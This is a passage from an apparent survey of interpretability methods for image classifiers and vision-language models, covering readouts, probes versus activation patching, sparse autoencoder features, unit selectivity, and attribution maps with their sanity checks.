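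*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reads the same token more simply, by applying the classifier's head to [CLS] after each layer and recording the earliest layer at which the correct class ranks first. This record can mislead in two ways that *PatchLens* (2026) describes for language models. Later layers may overwrite an answer that ranks first at layer 10, and information that the model uses may never rank first.

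Vilas and colleagues also applied the class weights to the network's parameters. Each MLP layer can add fixed vectors to a token, in amounts that depend on the token's content, and multiplying one of these vectors by E shows which classes it promotes. One vector in block 11 of ViT-B/32 most strongly promotes racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. Another promotes wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider, harvestman and spider web. Such a vector could help explain why the network labeled a picture "wolf spider" and not "zebra", but it would contribute little to the difference in score between two kinds of spider if it promotes both about equally.

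They compared their method with linear probes by removing tokens. Each token was scored by how much more strongly [CLS] would represent the correct class if it attended slightly more to that token. Removing up to 60% of the tokens, lowest scores first, did not reduce the accuracy of ViT-B/32. They repeated the test with scores from probes, which they had trained on ten images per class for each token position and layer. In some inner layers the probes predicted the class more accurately than the class weights did, but the probes' scores did not significantly predict which tokens the network's decision depended on.

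This supports the suspicion that probes find class information that the network ignores. But the comparison is uneven, because the attention-based measure estimates a token's effect on [CLS], whereas the probe scores measure only what the token contains. Part of the advantage may come from this difference and not from the class weights. Removing tokens in order of their plain identifiability would have been a fairer test.

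### A transformer that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching. They took a ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet and trained it further to count black shapes, with ten new classes for the numbers 1 to 10. A square filled exactly one patch and a rectangle filled three, so they knew which tokens held an object. They made 100 pictures for each number and used three quarters of them for training. The network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test pictures.

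In Huang and Chang's main example, one picture shows a square A and a rectangle B, and the paired picture shows only A. The network outputs "2" for the first and "1" for the second. They copied activations from one run into the same position and layer of the other, and measured the difference between the scores for "2" and "1".

| Copied activation | Direction | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
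| Object B | From two objects to one | Early |
| Empty patches in B's place | From one object to two | Early |
| Object A, which is in both pictures | From two objects to one | Middle |
| Object A, which is in both pictures | From one object to two | Middle |
| [CLS] | From two objects to one | Final |
| [CLS] | From one object to two | Final |

The results for B are unsurprising, since copying its activations early on amounts to adding or deleting an object. Exchanging A's activation in the middle layers changed the answer to match the picture that the activation came from, which is stranger because both pictures contain A. By then, A's token must have held some information about how many objects the whole picture contained.

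Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the count from one object token, one background token and [CLS] per picture. All the probes did badly in the early layers. In the middle layers, accuracy on [CLS] rose above 90%, but copying [CLS] there did not change the answer. At the depth where copying object tokens did change the answer, the probes could only weakly decode the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer had any effect.

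| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Weakly decodable, changes the answer | Over 90% decodable, no effect |
| [CLS] | Over 90% decodable, no effect | Changes the answer |

An investigator who trusted the probes would have picked the wrong token in the middle layers and might have thought the object tokens still had influence in the final ones. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still moving information from the object tokens to [CLS] in the middle layers, so a copied [CLS] has no lasting effect because later blocks write the count into it again. On this account, the transfer is over by the final layers. The network's design guarantees that patch tokens have no effect after the last block, but it doesn't guarantee this for the layers just before, so the experiment was needed to test those layers.

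Patching gives independent evidence that the information in the middle layers was imprecise. Weak decoding alone could be due to weak probes, which had about 750 training pictures for vectors of 768 numbers. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's activation from a picture with three objects into a picture with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 in two of the middle layers but never reached 3. In a case with four objects, copying the rectangle and one square raised the answer from 1 to 3 at first, to only 2 one layer later, and not at all in the layers after that. They tested 20 pairs of pictures in all and report the same general pattern.

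The network in this study counts objects rather than identifying them. No single patch shows how many objects a picture contains, so the network has to combine patches before any token can hold the answer. A patch of stripes can by itself be evidence for "zebra" over "horse", so class evidence might become readable and affect the output much earlier. Huang and Chang also studied only one trained network and very artificial pictures. Their results establish that what a probe can read in a vision transformer can differ from what drives the output, but how often this happens when a classifier recognizes an animal is still unknown.

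### Object information in multimodal models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. They consist of an image encoder (often called the vision tower), a connector that translates the encoder's output, and a language model that writes the answer. Developers often start from an existing encoder such as CLIP and train it further as part of the whole system. Chen and colleagues probed three encoders before and after this training, again on grayscale pictures, and then probed the image tokens inside the language model. The table shows how accurately the probes named the object, out of 708 kinds, at the best layer.

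| Model | Original encoder | Encoder after joint training | Inside the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 65.0% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 64.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| PaliGemma | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that joint training probably changed the format of the object information in mPLUG-Owl's vision tower, although probing the tower alone would probably suggest that the information had been destroyed. The language model receives the picture only through that tower, so it could not have recovered the object's identity if the tower had lost it. With a blank picture, the probes inside the language model stayed near the baseline, so the language model was not supplying the answers without the image. Most of the recovery in mPLUG-Owl happened in the connector, before the information reached the language model.

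In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used readouts to find out why such models give wrong answers. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. They then passed the image tokens from each layer through the language model's own output layer and measured how many rival words ranked below the correct one (for example, "red" and "blue" below "yellow"). A small classifier combined these scores across layers, and a separate probe checked whether the model had located the object. They estimated that LLaVA-1.6-7B had encoded the evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of its errors, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 70.0%. Allowing for mistakes by the probe, they put the lower bounds at 77.5% and 61.0%.

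They also tested this diagnosis by increasing the model's attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence, compared with 12% of the others. The readout therefore partly predicted the model's behaviour, although about three quarters of the errors it marked as correctable stayed wrong. The questions were about an object's properties, and the model did not have to name the object.

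A readout can also produce an answer that doesn't depend on the picture. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) asked three models whether an object was present. When the models answered wrongly, the correct "yes" or "no" still ranked first in some middle layer in 68% to 91% of cases. But the middle layers favoured "yes" in at least 95% of cases where the model had wrongly answered "no", and favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of cases where it had wrongly answered "yes". A readout that favoured "yes" for every picture would produce the same pattern.

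Zhang then patched whole layers and almost never corrected an error, which he took as evidence that the encoded answer has no causal effect. But the correct answer for each donor picture was always the opposite of the correct answer for the original picture. If the model wrongly output "no", the inserted activations came from a picture for which "no" was right. Since those activations would have supported the error even if the model used the encoded answer, the experiment can't show whether it does.

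For object recognition specifically, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They swapped activations between pictures of different objects while keeping the question fixed. In Qwen3-VL-4B, swapping the image tokens shifted the answer to the other picture's object, while swapping the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. The model therefore used object information held in the image tokens. When the prompt listed possible answers, however, some of the information travelled through the question's tokens instead.

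In the newest models studied, probes can recover much more than the models report in their answers. According to *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B gave the exact number of objects of each colour in only 3.0% of cases. Probes on its vision tower got 21.0%, 61.7% or 77.0% right, so the size of the gap depends on which type of probe the investigator chooses. The same study covers Gemma4-31B, and *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which alters activations as well as locating concepts in them, covers models up to Qwen3-VL-32B. A limited search found no published readout study of a closed frontier model. Outside researchers can't normally run one because they don't have access to the model's activations.

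### Defining representation by what can be recovered

Some researchers would not regard unused information as a problem. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define representation by recovery alone. If h is a state of the network and π is a procedure for reading it, then:

h represents s if and only if π(h) = s

What the state represents doesn't depend on what caused it. If π is a person's report, and the person looks at a rope but reports a snake, the brain activity represents a snake. This lets Onoo and colleagues describe illusions and dreams, in which a state's content differs from what is in front of the eyes.

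In image networks, their π searches for a picture that would produce the given activations. They added noise to the activations of VGG19, a convolutional network, and tried to recover the original pictures. In the lower layers, they succeeded even when the correlation between noisy and original activations was only 0.3. Recovery worked with more noise for pictures the network classified correctly than for those it misclassified, especially in later layers, though they compared only eight pictures of each kind.

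If someone can recover the whole photograph from a layer, that layer represents the zebra, the grass and the fog by this definition. The definition is useful for finding out what a layer preserves, but it can't identify which of these determined the label. One could instead let π be the rest of the network, from that layer to the final answer. The layer would then represent "zebra" exactly when the network outputs "zebra", but the definition wouldn't explain how the remaining layers produce that output.

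For the foggy photograph, the engineer could begin by applying the class weights to [CLS] after every block. Suppose "zebra" ranks first after block 9 but "horse" ranks first after block 12. The last three blocks then reversed the order, and she can compare their contributions to see which added most to the lead of "horse". She can't see from the readout which patches supplied that evidence, or whether changing them would restore the label. If "zebra" never ranks first, she can't conclude that the fog erased the evidence for it, because that evidence may be in other tokens or in a form that the class weights don't pick up. In either case she has to change activations to find out what the label depended on, and she can use the readout to help choose where to start.

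## Describing what units and learned features respond to

A readout can show the engineer that block 11 did most to put "zebra" ahead of "horse", but not whether block 11 responded to the stripes, the mane, the grass or something else in the photograph. To find out, researchers describe parts of a network by the pictures that activate them. The parts are either units, which are single numbers in a layer's output, or features, which are directions in a layer's activations that a second network has learned to pick out. A description such as "stripes" indicates when a unit or feature is active, but not whether its activity affected the class score.

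### Finding pictures that activate a unit

The simplest method is to run many pictures through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate one unit, and look at the top few. Suppose the top nine pictures for a unit all show zebras on grassland. The unit might respond to stripes, black next to white, a four-legged outline or grassland, because every picture contains all four. Cropping each picture to the patch with the highest activation narrows the choice, but it doesn't separate properties that occur in the same patch.

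Feature visualization makes a new picture instead. The investigator starts from random pixels x and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the unit's activation a(x):

x ← x + step size × gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels

Extra constraints usually keep the generated image from turning into noise. If the image shows wavy stripes but no animal or grass, the best guess is that the unit responds to stripes.

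The unit's reaction to this artificial picture may have little to do with its reaction to a zebra. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks process such synthesized pictures along different paths from natural ones. Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that synthesized pictures can show compelling structure that is only weakly tied to the computation they are meant to explain. If one group of earlier units activates the unit on the artificial stripes and a different group activates it on photographs, the visualization reflects a path that the network does not use for the zebra photograph.

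Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the investigator's eye with a score. It needs pictures in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. For each picture, the method takes the region where the unit's activation exceeds a high threshold and compares it with the region that annotators marked. With pixels counted over all pictures, the score is:

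overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Suppose the unit exceeds its threshold on 1,000 pixels, annotators marked 1,500 pixels as stripes, and 500 pixels are in both regions. Together the regions cover 2,000 pixels, so the overlap is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25. The unit is named after the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap is large enough. Researchers can use this score to compare thousands of units, but they can only name a unit after a concept that someone has marked.

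### Sparse autoencoders

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In an earlier example, unit P held stripes plus mane and unit Q held stripes minus mane, so the pictures that activate P most would mix zebras with long-maned horses. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations.

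A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector z, and its decoder rebuilds the original from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The matrices W and the constants b come from training, which minimizes:

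loss = mean squared difference between x̂ and x + λ × mean of |z|

The first term penalizes an inaccurate copy, the second pushes most of the numbers in z to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) expanded vectors of 768 numbers into 8,192 features with λ = 0.01. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and instead keeps the k largest numbers in z and sets the others to zero.

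For the zebra photograph, P is 3 and Q is 1. An SAE that has learned the direction (1, 1) for stripes and (1, −1) for mane can write this as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1), which recovers the stripe value of 2 and the mane value of 1. Using P and Q themselves as features would reproduce the vector just as accurately, but a picture with stripes and no mane would then activate two features instead of one. The sparsity term therefore favours stripes and mane, as long as the training pictures often contain one without the other.

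In a real network, nobody knows the right features in advance. Hu and colleagues point out that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity. Separately trained SAEs can find different individual features, although the larger subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. A claim that a network "has a stripe feature" is therefore partly a claim about the particular SAE used to find it.

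### From colour to object parts

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) conducted the broadest survey of such features in vision transformers in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of an ordinary vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. They described 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all, using the pictures, patches and classes that activated each feature most.

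Raters found features easier to interpret than units in every layer. They scored 640 examples per layer as interpretable, perhaps interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which were features and which were units. Sixteen people from outside the field reached the same conclusion. Both groups found the early and late layers easier to interpret than the middle ones, where features responded to things like the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

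The features progress from colours and lines in the early layers to object parts and whole objects in the late ones, much as in convolutional networks. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies within a single patch. In the second layer, a family of curve detectors covers all angles, with each detector responding to one. Other features respond to a certain row, column or patch regardless of what it shows. A feature several layers later responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

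These descriptions are good evidence about how the classifier processes images, but weaker evidence about how it recognizes objects. They show which intermediate results exist at which depth, and the corner detector shows a side effect of cutting pictures into patches. Curve and position detectors, however, are used for every class, as edge filters are. The forehead feature probably helps the classifier tell a zebra from a fire truck, but it may not help with telling a zebra from a horse.

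### Selectivity and importance

A natural next step is to look for parts that respond to one class and hardly to others. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) observes that researchers in practice assess specialization through such selectivity, as a proxy for intervening directly. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's selectivity as:

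selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on zebras and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit equally active on all classes has a selectivity of 0.

Morcos and colleagues removed units from trained networks and found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell without it. They got similar results with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

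They measured importance by accuracy over all classes together, which can hide damage to a single class. In an earlier invented example, removing the stripe detector lowered accuracy on zebras from 90% to 20%. If zebras are one of 1,000 equally common classes, overall accuracy falls by only 70 / 1,000 = 0.07 points. Removing an edge filter used for every class could lower it by more than 80 points. Overall accuracy therefore makes parts that do processing look more important than a unit that settles the label for one animal. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) made this objection and found that selectivity predicts damage to specific classes reasonably well.

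Redundancy among units also makes the result harder to interpret. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the finding of Morcos and colleagues for single units but found signs that selectivity is beneficial when it removed units cumulatively. Experiments on whole groups of units also suggest a benefit. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* silenced a network's face-selective units and measured how much recognition of each category suffered. Categories that activated those units more strongly tended to suffer larger losses, with a correlation of −0.61. The Kempner Institute's article on the same work gives dog breeds as an example of the affected categories. "Face-selective" was a fair description of what the units respond to, but it did not identify the labels that depended on them, since ImageNet has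 few classes of human face.

Measuring a unit's selectivity is no substitute for removing the unit and testing the effect. *Much Easier Said Than Done* notes that linear probes rank highly selective units as the most important, yet removing those units causes only small losses, and only in some cases.

The term is also loose. Dipani and Murty (2026) explain in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* that a unit counts as face-selective whether it responds only to faces or responds to everything and slightly more to faces. Using the same strict threshold throughout, they found units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in all 36 trained networks they examined and in none of 20 untrained ones. But these units responded differently to 515 natural pictures than the corresponding brain areas did, and the brain areas' responses were almost identical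 from person to person.

Dipani and Murty then used network units to predict activity in those brain areas. The predictions still worked without the selective units, and the selective units alone were not enough to make them. This is evidence against treating selective units as models of the brain's face area, but predictions of brain scans can't show whether the network needs those units to label images.

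### Blurring the landing gear or suppressing the feature

For SAE features, Sharma ran both kinds of experiment on the same network. He trained a convolutional classifier to tell 70 families of aircraft apart, which it did with 92.2% accuracy. He then trained an SAE on the classifier's last feature layer, which divides each picture into 49 cells. He chose eight features that looked interpretable, such as those for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and took the 50 patches that activated each one most.

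In the first experiment, he blurred a block of up to three by three cells around each patch and compared the result with blurring a random block elsewhere in the same picture. In the second, he left the picture unchanged and set the feature to zero in all 49 cells. His measurements included the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

| Average over the eight features | Drop in score of correct class | Drop in margin | Labels changed |
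|---|---|---|---|
| Region around the patch blurred | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Random region blurred | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Feature suppressed everywhere | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Random feature suppressed everywhere | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

So the features mark regions that the classifier depends on, but blurring such a region lowers the margin about 43 times as much as suppressing the feature that marked it. Later layers can't have compensated much for the suppressed feature, since only averaging and the final classification follow this layer. Blurring removes everything in the region, so other features must carry most of what the classifier used there. Sharma similarly concludes that the evidence is spread over many features and places, and suggests suppressing related features in groups.

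The separate results for each feature are instructive.

| Main theme of the feature | Share of its top patches from one aircraft family | Drop in margin, region blurred | Drop in margin, feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairings under the wing flaps | 36% | 6.29 | 0.00 |
| Windows of airliners | 78% | 4.01 | 0.02 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 78% | 4.80 | 0.03 |
| Windows of business jets | 90% | 5.09 | 0.04 |
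| Struts of biplanes | 98% | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| Rear landing gear, Boeing 737 | 100% | 5.69 | 0.11 |
| Landing gear strut, Dash 8 | 100% | 5.40 | 0.16 |
| Wing and engine area, Boeing 747 | 100% | 4.62 | 0.35 |

The feature for fairings picks out the most important regions as measured by blurring, but suppressing it has no effect on the margin, which is one label's lead over its rivals. The four most class-selective features have the four largest effects on the margin when suppressed, so selectivity seems to be of some use when the margin is the measure. This evidence comes from eight features that Sharma picked by hand from 8,192 in one network, and even the largest effect never changed a label.

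### Checking the descriptions

Sharma named his features by eye and notes that none responds to only one aircraft part. The landing gear features, for example, sometimes respond to engines. Three other studies from 2026 examined how reliable such descriptions are.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test from research on language models. A program captions each patch of a picture, and a language model uses the captions and activations from five pictures to generate a tentative description of what the feature responds to. The model then uses this description to predict the feature's activations on ten other pictures, half of them chosen at random. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the feature's score. This score is useful because a good description should let a reader predict when the feature is active.

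Across 27 SAEs, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though nearly all of them explained more than 90% of the variation in the activations they copied, so an SAE can evidently reproduce a layer without making it readable. Chiaburu and colleagues also computed six common measures of SAE quality, including how sparse the features are, how similar their directions are to one another, and how similar the pictures that activate each feature are. None of these measures correlated strongly with the prediction score, and only three pairs correlated strongly with each other. Two of those correlations contradicted theory, because the sparser SAEs had more similar directions when they should have had more distinct ones.

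Captions lose visual detail, so a low score may result from the captions rather than the feature. The check against human judgement was also small, comparing the language model with 16 people on two features and 14 pictures. The correlation was 0.62, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used concepts that people had already marked, such as the colours and patterns of birds' body parts. They matched each concept to up to three features, because an SAE may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. To make sure that the match was more than a coincidence, they built pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for example the same bird with a plain and a striped belly. Their score for a match is:

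score = average change in features matched to the added concept − average change in features matched to the removed concept

Each change is 1 if the matched features switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 otherwise. If the "striped" features switch on in 60% of pairs and never switch off, and the "plain" features switch off in 50% and never switch on, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

Klotz and colleagues computed this and several other measures for trained SAEs, for an untrained SAE with random weights, and for random activations. Their own score dropped to near zero for both random versions. A popular measure of whether a feature has a single meaning barely changed, and on another common measure the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones. Some published evidence that SAE features are interpretable may therefore rest on measures on which random features would also score well.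 The trained SAEs did pass the stricter test, but making them larger sometimes worsened the results. With TopK SAEs on the bird pictures, adding features improved the match to the annotations but made the features' response to an actual change of plumage much worse.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address the problem of properties that always occur together. They change one feature in a patch's activations and turn the result back into a picture. If h is the patch's activation vector, z the feature's strength and w its direction, the edited vector is:

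h′ = h + (γ − 1) × z × w

Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 exaggerate it. A separately trained decoder then generates an image from the edited vectors. For one feature, the photographs that activated it most suggested that it might respond to pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. In the reconstructions, increasing the feature turned the tail white and changed nothing else.

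To measure the benefit, Gu and colleagues gave a language model different kinds of evidence about 1,000 features and asked which of two new pictures would activate each feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. On one set of bird photographs with DINOv3 activations, the results were:

| Evidence | Correct |
|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% |
| Pictures that activate the feature most | 66.3% |
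| The same plus reconstructions | 68.2% |
| Pictures that activate it most and least | 73.0% |
| All pictures plus reconstructions | 74.8% |

The written description, which most studies publish, did worst. Adding reconstructions to both kinds of photograph helped in seven of eight comparisons, but showing pictures that *don't* activate the feature helped more and takes no extra work. The edits are also imprecise. After the network processed the new picture, the edited patch feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

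All three studies test whether a description fits a feature. None of the tests measures class scores, so a feature can have a description that fits and still have no influence on the label.

### Features as a vocabulary

Researchers who work with SAEs can accept most of this criticism and still defend describing features. An explanation of why the network chose "zebra" has to name the parts it connects, and "unit 88 raises unit 412" doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what either unit responds to. On this view, descriptions provide the terms for a causal explanation, and a feature's small effect doesn't count against describing it, because each feature is one piece of evidence among many.

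The vocabulary may also contain concepts an investigator would not think to look for. Gu and colleagues traced features of the [CLS] token back to the patch features that support them. In one case the most influential patch feature was an "elsewhere" concept, which they consider essential for indicating that an object is present. They take the term from *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2026), where Fel and colleagues describe concepts in DINOv2 that respond everywhere in a picture except on the object, and that a classifier uses. In pictures of zebras, for example, such a feature might overlap with grass in one picture and sky in the next, but never with the zebra, so Network Dissection could hardly identify it.

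Kim and colleagues offer the best evidence that features work better than units for this purpose. They started from the features in the last layer that matter most to a class score and traced back, layer by layer, those that support them. They then kept only the selected features, set all others to their median values, and measured how much of the class score survived:

faithfulness = [m(selected) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

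Here m is the score of the target class minus the average score of all classes. They repeated the test on 1,500 ImageNet pictures with selections of different sizes and averaged the results.

| What they kept | Vision transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Units selected the same way | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

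A set of features can therefore account for most of a class score even if, as with the aircraft, a single feature accounts for very little. But the measure m compares the target class with the average of 1,000 classes. A fur feature that raises the "zebra" and "horse" scores equally counts in full, because it raises both relative to classes such as "fire truck" and "teapot". If m were the difference between the "zebra" and "horse" scores, the fur feature would contribute nothing to it.

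## Maps of the pixels that matter to a label

Attribution maps, which many papers call saliency maps or heatmaps, show where in a photograph a method finds evidence for a label, which a description of a fur feature doesn't. The investigator picks a class score, and the method weights each pixel or region of the photograph by its influence on that score. The weights are easy to read when displayed as colours over a zebra, but they can easily mislead, because a map that highlights the animal looks like a good explanation even if the method would have highlighted it for any label.

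### Three ways to compute a map

The simplest map is the gradient of the class score S with respect to the pixels x:

map(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each entry in a gradient map is the rate at which the score would change if one pixel changed slightly. If the score is 2 × pixel 1 + 0.5 × pixel 2, and the pixels have values of 0.1 and 0.9, the gradient is four times as large for pixel 1, even though pixel 1 contributed 0.2 to the score and pixel 2 contributed 0.45. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel's value gives these contributions, and researchers use the products as a map too. SmoothGrad instead averages the gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and integrated gradients averages them over a series of pictures that runs from a blank one to the photograph.

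Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If A(k) is the map of feature k in that layer and Z is the number of cells in it, the method computes:

α(k) = (1/Z) × sum over all cells of ∂S/∂A(k)

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(sum over k of α(k) × A(k))

So α(k) is the average effect of feature k on the score, and the ReLU sets negative cells to zero. We can spread the stripe value of 2 and the mane value of 1 from the earlier example over a layer with four cells. One cell contains the zebra's flank, another contains its neck, and the other two contain grass. The zebra weights of 1.5 for stripes and 1 for mane give α values of 1.5 / 4 = 0.375 and 1 / 4 = 0.25.

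| Cell | Stripes | Mane | Map for "zebra" | Map for "horse" | Map for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 (−1 before ReLU) | 2.5 |
| Neck | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Grass (each cell) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map for "zebra" is brightest on the neck, where stripes and mane coincide. But the mane favours "horse", so the flank did more to put "zebra" ahead of "horse". The last column shows this because it uses score(zebra) − score(horse) as S. The formula allows this, but a standard map explains one score at a time.

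Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it up backwards, layer by layer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule as:

R(i) = sum over j of [z(i,j) / sum over all inputs i of z(i,j)] × R(j)

Here z(i,j) is what unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer, and R is relevance. Each unit passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score. The zebra score of 4 first splits into 3 for stripes and 1 for mane. If two earlier units contributed 1.5 and 0.5 to the stripe value, they receive 3 × 1.5 / 2 = 2.25 and 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. One popular variant of LRP, the z⁺ rule, ignores negative contributions, which gives cleaner pictures.

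All three methods show where the evidence for a score lies, but seldom what the network found there. Wan and colleagues distinguish the two as localization and semantic interpretability. A bright flank on a map, for example, doesn't necessarily mean that the network detected stripes. A map also doesn't show how the network combined its evidence. On a photograph of a bronzed cowbird, it might highlight both the red eye and the black feathers, but it would look much the same whether the network needed both or either would have been enough. Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal explanation would extract the whole causal chain from input to output, and that nobody has one.

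### Randomizing the weights and the labels

By 2018 there were many such methods, and researchers often judged them by how convincing the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't rely on looks alone.

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. It began with the layer that computes the class scores and worked down to the first layer, which took 17 steps in Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. It also randomized single layers while keeping the rest. The second test shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures, so a map that explains what a network learned about digits or clothes should differ between this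 network and one trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Weights randomized | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Object still visible, signs scrambled | Object still visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still lights up |

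Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient that sets every negative value to zero at each ReLU on the way back from the score to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed the first test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as fully passing. SmoothGrad also responded strongly to randomization, though according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) its map became a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

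The mixed results in the third row show why judging these maps by eye is unreliable. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the network, the bird was still visible in the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. Yet the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive lost nearly all correlation with the original almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. These methods multiply the pixel values by another quantity, so the picture stays visible whatever that quantity is. Multiplying an image of a handwritten digit by random numbers also gives something that looks like the digit.

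Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no classifier, and found them strikingly similar. They also showed how edges can appear without any learning. In a network with one convolutional filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby positions activate the filter. That pattern stays the same across a plain surface and changes at an edge, even if the filter's weights are random.

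A network with random weights can't recognize a zebra. If its map matches the trained network's map, the similarity comes from the photograph and the network's architecture, not from anything the trained network learned about zebras. The outline in the map might still coincide with the evidence the trained network used, but the map doesn't show that it does.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) corrects one of the results. A bug in the code for guided backpropagation had kept its maps identical when the early layers were randomized. With the bug fixed, the maps changed when the early layers were randomized, but still did not change when the later ones were, including the layer that computes the class scores. This failure is serious because that layer contains the weights that separate "zebra" from "horse".

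### Why some maps ignore the label

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input picture in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters. The plain gradient gives random noise in the same network.

A two-pixel patch shows how this happens. The patch is (1, 0), and four filters respond to it. Each filter has a weight for each class, which sets how much the filter affects that class's score.

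| Filter | Weight for "zebra" | Weight for "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 1 |

The true gradient is the sum of the filters, each multiplied by its weight. For "zebra" it is (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 2) = (1, −2), and for "horse" it is (1, −1). Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, which gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0) for "zebra" and (1, 2) + (1, −2) = (2, 0) for "horse". Both results are brighter copies of the original patch. A filter responds only if it points roughly the same way as the patch, so adding up responding filters with positive weights reproduces the patch. The parts of the filters that point in other directions cancel exactly in this example, and they nearly cancel with hundreds of random filters.

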